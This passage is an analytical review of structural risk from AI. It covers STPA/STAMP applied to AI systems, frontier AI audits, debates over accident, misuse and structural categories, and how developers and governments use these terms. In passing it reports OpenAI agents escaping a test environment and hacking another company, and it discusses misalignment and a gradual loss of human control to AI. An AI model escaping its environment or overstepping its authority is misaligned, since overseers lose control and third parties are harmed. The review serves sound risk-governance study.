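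An STPA of nuclear deterrence would have the same problem. The loss is easy to define, and each government controls its own forces, but nobody controls both sides' forces. One side may see being ready to launch at the first warning of attack as a safeguard, while the other sees it as a hazard.

A treaty can supply some of the missing control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's requirements for cooperation closely match the parts of a control structure. A shared definition of the problem identifies the losses, agreed limits are the constraints, monitoring provides feedback, and punishment is a control action. But states have to build this controller themselves and can withdraw from it.

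### What tests of a model cannot show

A thorough test of Uber's driving software might have exposed its trouble with pedestrians, but it would not have revealed that Uber had removed the second operator or that supervisors were ignoring the video. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a model that warns doctors of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in premature babies. Even if an audit found the model's accuracy and fairness acceptable, a baby could still die because a doctor misread an imperfect alert or trusted it too much.

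Most outside assessments of advanced AI would miss problems of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that assessors concentrated on technical systems, often just the models, and comparatively rarely examined a company's safety culture. Most assessors had only an ordinary user's access. Their assessments also covered a single point in time, although companies frequently update their systems.

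Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone draws a conclusion about a whole system or company from examining one part. They want auditors to look at entire organisations, including how they use AI internally and make decisions about safety, though they do not design their audits for structural risks. They also describe pressure on safety teams to approve products early to meet release dates. A benchmark score cannot show whether a team faced such pressure, so assessments based on these scores are weakest where competition is likely to cause harm.

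### Using STAMP and STPA on AI

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems to test whether it could fill this gap. The first was the sepsis warning model, under development in the Netherlands, which uses linear regression, a simple statistical method. The second was a Canadian project to control insulin doses by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions. The third was a group of image generators that artists use to make storyboards.

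The lead author carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and experts' knowledge. For the sepsis model, she relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with the model's developers. For the insulin project, she met monthly for eight months with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom had developed algorithms for insulin injection. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

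The four steps worked, but the researchers had to adapt them. They counted losses of privacy, creativity and diversity as well as death and injury. They drew boundaries around how people develop and use a model, because developers control the data and design but not exactly what the model learns. They also found that an AI system's role can change. The sepsis model is advisory when doctors are free to ignore its alerts, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow them.

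The step of finding unsafe control actions needed the least change. In the last step, the researchers added scenarios in which retraining, updates or new uses change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. They also found organisational causes, such as model developers who had no way to report problems to the people who made their dataset. For the image generators, they identified a scenario in which staff lack time to review a dataset before launch. Engineers might account for a race between companies through scenarios like this one.

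The study shows that people can apply STPA to quite different kinds of AI. The researchers did not compare STPA with other methods, so the study does not show that it finds more hazards or prevents more harm than they do. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and that diagrams of control and feedback are poor at representing collaboration and social influence. None of their cases involved AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. OpenAI's agents that escaped a test environment and hacked another company would be a much harder test, because analysts can identify a missing constraint that no one knows how to impose.

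In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues made a broader case for STAMP. They argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe however high its AUC ("area under the curve"), a common measure of how well a model distinguishes between cases. Engineers have used STAMP to find hazards in several other fields where people, organisations and machines interact. It includes managers and regulators in the analysis, and it does not require estimating the probability of accidents that nobody can predict well.

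Perrow's work suggests that if complexity causes accidents, adding controls could cause more of them. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who answers that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against that model. Redesigning the system to remove a hazard is better, because it reduces both risk and complexity. Leveson's answer is a good one when engineers can keep the model up to date, but many AI companies may struggle to do so because they change their products so often.

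Kroll and colleagues caution that STAMP's tools may need changes, because developers train AI systems on examples instead of specifying every behaviour. Translating social and ethical harms into engineering terms may also strip out much of what matters about them. They add that a very detailed analysis can give false confidence, since people may assume a system that passes is safe, even though the analysis covers only what its authors chose to include.

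Kroll and colleagues also recognise that no method works if managers ignore it. Their most practical example is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Executives agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and when a service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually override the limit, but they must explain why afterwards. The arrangement works because outages lose the company money and damage its reputation. Where safety goes against a company's interests in both the short and the long term, Kroll and colleagues think the constraint has to come from outside, such as from a regulator.

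## How governance writers have used and disputed the idea

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective, but other writers soon listed structural risks as a third category beside accidents and misuse. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, did so the same year in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They used "accident" for technical failures, "misuse" for direct misapplications of a system, and "structural risks" for AI's broader effects on society and its institutions, such as joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions.

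This usage took over only half of the 2019 idea. The other half, how incentives shape AI, was the main subject of their paper, but they treated it as a collective action problem: most companies would like everyone to be careful, yet each gains by hurrying. Askell and colleagues named five conditions that help companies cooperate:

- Developers trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if they all cooperate.
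- A developer loses little if it is careful and the others are not.
- A developer gains little by cheating.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Askell and colleagues warned that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and that companies entering a market later often do better. Their paper suggests that researchers can study competition structurally without a category called structural risk.

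*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (November 2019) uses "systemic" for risks that come from neither accidents nor malicious use, and "structural" for the approach needed to understand them. It counts the race to develop AI as itself a systemic risk, because the race weakens safety and ethical standards. If later writers had kept the two words apart, they might have avoided some of the arguments that followed.

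Dafoe wrote of "structural risks" in 2020, although he still called structure a lens. He gave the example of the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or group for these results, or to find a moment just before the harm when somebody could have prevented it. The engine is a safer example than the railways of 1914, since its contribution to climate change is not in serious doubt. But the list mixes intended harms with unintended ones. Air forces built strategic bombers to destroy things, so in that case only the engine's inventors and manufacturers can plausibly say they meant no harm.

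Dafoe also thought that how people view the risk from AI should affect how they spend money and effort. People who expect the main danger to be a single superintelligent machine will concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, while those who expect AI to transform society more as electricity did will also want to support work across social science and policy. He argued that indirect causes can deserve more attention than direct ones, just as reducing smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy.

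By 2022, the three-part list had appeared in legal writing. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) names accident, misuse and structural risks, citing the Lawfare article in a footnote, and says that organisations developing and deploying AI need to manage all three. This fits awkwardly with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point that one organisation can often do little about structural causes.

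### Lens or category

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), the governance researcher Sam Clarke and Whittlestone tried to clear up the confusion by stressing that one can take a structural perspective on any risk, including misuse. For example, researchers who want to build a reputation may publish models that other people then use to spread misinformation. Spreading misinformation is misuse, but the researchers' incentive to publish is a structural cause of it.

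If structure is a lens, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because structural and other causes can each be necessary for the same harm. Suppose a company releases a flawed model because a rival is about to release one, and the flaw causes a disaster. Without the race, the company would have found the flaw in testing, so removing either the race or the flaw would have prevented all of the harm. Each therefore seems to account for 100 per cent of it.

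Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how much structural causes matter to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They allowed that a writer could define structural risks as those in which structural causes matter most, as long as the writer says so and accepts that the boundary is vague.

They also described two groups of risks that the lens makes easier to see. The first is AI risks with structural causes, including cases where competition leads people to gradually hand control to AI systems, although nobody is malicious or incompetent. The second is risks that may not look like AI risks, such as a higher chance of nuclear war because AI has exposed hidden weapons. These groups match the two directions in the 2019 article, and both overlap with accidents and misuse.

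Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, turned these two groups into classes and added a third, feedback loops:

| Class | What comes first | Kilian's example |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | A norm or incentive | Developers' habit of sharing their work openly spreads models whose dangers nobody has found yet |
| Antecedent AI system causes | A technology | Algorithms that choose what people see on social media push them towards more extreme content |
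| Deleterious feedback loops | Each drives the other | China merges civilian and military research, the United States restricts chip exports, and China speeds up its own chip production |

The third class is useful because a loop can keep making a problem worse after its original cause has gone. Relaxing one export rule, for instance, might not end the distrust between two countries. But the classes are hard to keep apart. Kilian calls the order of causes a chicken-and-egg problem and says that all structural risks involve feedback loops. If so, the third class cannot distinguish some structural risks from others. Kilian also concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective.

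Kilian's examples vary in strength. The paper supports its claim about social media and political polarisation partly by saying that it is widely believed. The paper is more useful as a set of prompts for analysts than as a way to sort or count risks.

Clarke later came to doubt that the abstraction was worth using, writing in a comment under the post that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mix, and that people should just keep all three in mind. That is sensible advice for someone investigating a single case, but a government planning a programme of work still has to decide who will look at incentives, and having a named category makes it more likely that somebody will.

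### Who is to blame

A second dispute concerned responsibility. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) objected to using these two terms for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). "Accident" suggested to him that nobody could have seen the disaster coming, which excuses developers too easily. "Misuse" suggested a villain who wanted to destroy the world, and almost nobody wants that. Krueger expected a case in between, in which fairly selfish people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

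He also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". In the same passage he recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, even though it warns against making such claims without defining the term. His claim is reasonable if it means that incentives contribute to most of the plausible disasters, but much harder to defend if it means that more careful engineering could not prevent them.

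Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the words "accident" and "structural" suggest the opposite of what Krueger claimed. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, he argued, while "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to take more care, when incentives will keep pushing them to take less.

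Competitive pressure can help explain a company's decision without excusing it. It helps explain why Boeing bypassed safety checks on the 737 MAX, for example, but Boeing still had a choice. A regulator can both penalise a company and change the industry's incentives.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended a different distinction, between an AI that kills people because somebody ordered it to and an AI that does something its designers never wanted, however negligent they had been. In his experience, newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume the first. He pointed out that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame.

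Byrnes agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover every risk. If two countries at war each had AI systems that followed their instructions, and the fighting killed everyone, he would not call the result an accident or necessarily misuse. This case is purely structural, and better control of each system would not prevent it.

One commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post proposed borrowing a scale from law that grades people by what they wanted and what they knew. Krueger's post included a similar scale. The table uses an invented example of a company whose trading software causes a market crash.

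| Level | The company's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the crash |
| Oblique intent | It wanted the profit and knew a crash would follow |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a chance of a crash |
| Negligence | It did not know, but should have |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know |

The scale improves on a choice between accident and misuse because it has names for the cases in between, where Krueger expects most of the danger. Rob Bensinger, replying to Krueger's post, saw a drawback in putting recklessness into the name of a risk, because engineers who do not feel reckless may conclude that the warning is about someone else. The scale also grades only one actor at a time. If ten firms each sold reasonably safe trading software and the programs caused a crash by reacting to one another, every firm might be graded near the bottom of the scale, and a lawyer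 would still need something like the structural perspective to explain the crash.

Much of this argument was about what Krueger and Byrnes each meant by "accident", and Byrnes eventually promised to add clarifying words where he could. Krueger said his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed with him.

Krueger and Byrnes disagreed about what to do, and agreeing on terms would not settle this. Krueger thought it would be easier for the world to agree never to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) than to agree to build it only once it is safe. Byrnes thought a delay might be feasible but a permanent halt was not. He thought somebody would eventually need instructions for building such a system safely, so technical research on them was essential. Krueger considered this an extremely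 ambitious goal and thought more researchers should aim for something more modest.

### What developers, auditors and governments do with the idea

Two years later, Shah was the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's main statement of its approach to safety. Dafoe, who had moved to the company, was also an author. The paper names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It splits most of what "accident" covered into misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system does not know that harm will follow.

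Shah and colleagues define structural risks using a version of the one-actor test. These are harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by changing one system's alignment or safety controls. Shah and colleagues say that a real case may belong to several of their four areas, so the areas are not a strict classification. They group risks by the kind of remedy each needs, which is a practical answer to the argument over lenses and categories.

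They then leave structural risks out of the rest of the paper because there are many of them, often needing separate solutions, and because developers have trouble addressing risks that may require new norms or institutions. Their examples of these risks range from AI companions that displace human relationships to a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy. They still expect some of their technical work to help. For instance, if developers can train a model to follow a loosely worded aim, regulators can set rules that would be too vague for ordinary software.

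A technical paper can reasonably stop there, but Google DeepMind is one of a few leading developers, so its own restraint could matter. The paper warns of a "race to the bottom on safety" and calls for common standards. It also says that severe harm from mistakes is more plausible in military uses, where competition could lead people to deploy AI despite the risks. The other three risk areas still have structural causes, even though the paper sets structural risks aside as an area.

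In their January 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies, Miles Brundage and colleagues similarly wrote that structural risks are "not a design target" for their audits. Their examples were people losing skills as they rely on AI, economic transformation, and a society more vulnerable to power cuts because it depends so heavily on AI. In a 2019 paper with Askell and Hadfield, Brundage had counted work on structural risks as part of responsible development.

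Their reason is that auditors need to be able to link a harm directly to something a company did or failed to do. They don't oppose auditing for structural risks, and they think companies could usefully disclose information about them. Their list still includes "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which are easier to link to a product.

To check the list, they compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The list covered every entry that involved the most advanced general-purpose systems and did very significant harm. This is good evidence that the list fits reported incidents, but little evidence of how common structural harms are, because a slow loss of skill across a profession would probably never appear as an incident.

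Governments have mostly used the word "systemic" rather than "structural". Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's misuse, accidents and structure. Dafoe was one of the report's many informal reviewers, but neither his role nor the resemblance shows that the third category came from the 2019 article.

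Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They discuss effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy. They deliberately limited their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, leaving topics such as bias and privacy to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. They discuss pressure to put speed ahead of safety in a different chapter, as an obstacle to managing risk. The report therefore treats AI's effect on society as a category of risk and the effect of incentives on AI as background, much as Askell and colleagues did.

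The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" with nearly the opposite emphasis. As Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote, the Act applies the term to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", and it ties the category to how capable the model is. A very capable model that could help someone make a biological weapon poses a systemic risk under the Act, whereas the report would class that risk as malicious use. Job losses from millions of people using reliable software are systemic in the report's sense but fit the Act's definition less easily.

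The Act probably makes this choice because a law must impose duties on someone, and a model has a provider, while a labour market does not. But testing a model will not show how much a society depends on it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), which assesses the Act and the EU's law on digital platforms, describes several levels at which systemic risk can arise. At one, the same model runs across much of a country's critical infrastructure, so one flaw could affect all of it at once. At another, officials build AI into government, finance or policing and make those institutions more fragile. In both cases, the danger depends on where people use the model as well as on what it can do.

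### Evidence that such harms occur

The evidence for structural harm is thinner than the evidence for misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) compares the two directly. It reports many criminal incidents, with strong evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud. It describes the effects in its category of "social cognition and structural risks" as building up over a long time, and says changes in employment, education and people's understanding of society are still emerging.

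Drawing on research from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. They also cite early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, and that a small share of the tens of millions of people who use AI companions become lonelier and spend less time with other people.

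Only some of this is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. A publisher that hires fewer junior writers because software is cheaper is responding to an incentive that its competitors also face. A person who trusts a chatbot too much may not be responding to competition. The evidence on employment is therefore more relevant, but it is harder to interpret, because companies stop hiring for many reasons and, unlike fraud, a job that was never advertised can't be reported.

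Evidence about AI agents is weaker still. A March 2026 study of 177,000 tools for agents described the structural risks from agents as mostly theoretical so far. A catalogue of tools is useful for showing what agents are equipped to do, but is less likely to show how using agents changes the behaviour of competing companies or states.

Expert opinion can help fill the gap, although it cannot show that a harm has occurred. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from around the world. In a Delphi study, panel members answer questions in rounds and can reconsider after seeing the group's answers. This panel ranked dozens of risks and put weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power and false information among the most important. It judged the information technology, finance and national security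 sectors especially vulnerable.

The panel's answers about responsibility are most relevant to the structural argument. The experts thought vulnerability was spread widely among users and the public, but assigned most of the responsibility to leading AI developers and those who govern AI. This division is common in other fields, and it works only if the responsible parties have adequate incentives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that the public currently bears costs that developers do not. It recommends regulation, legal liability, mandatory insurance, transparency and monitoring to shift those costs back to developers. Mandatory insurance, for example, could make a dangerous product more expensive to sell if insurers can estimate the danger well enough to price it.
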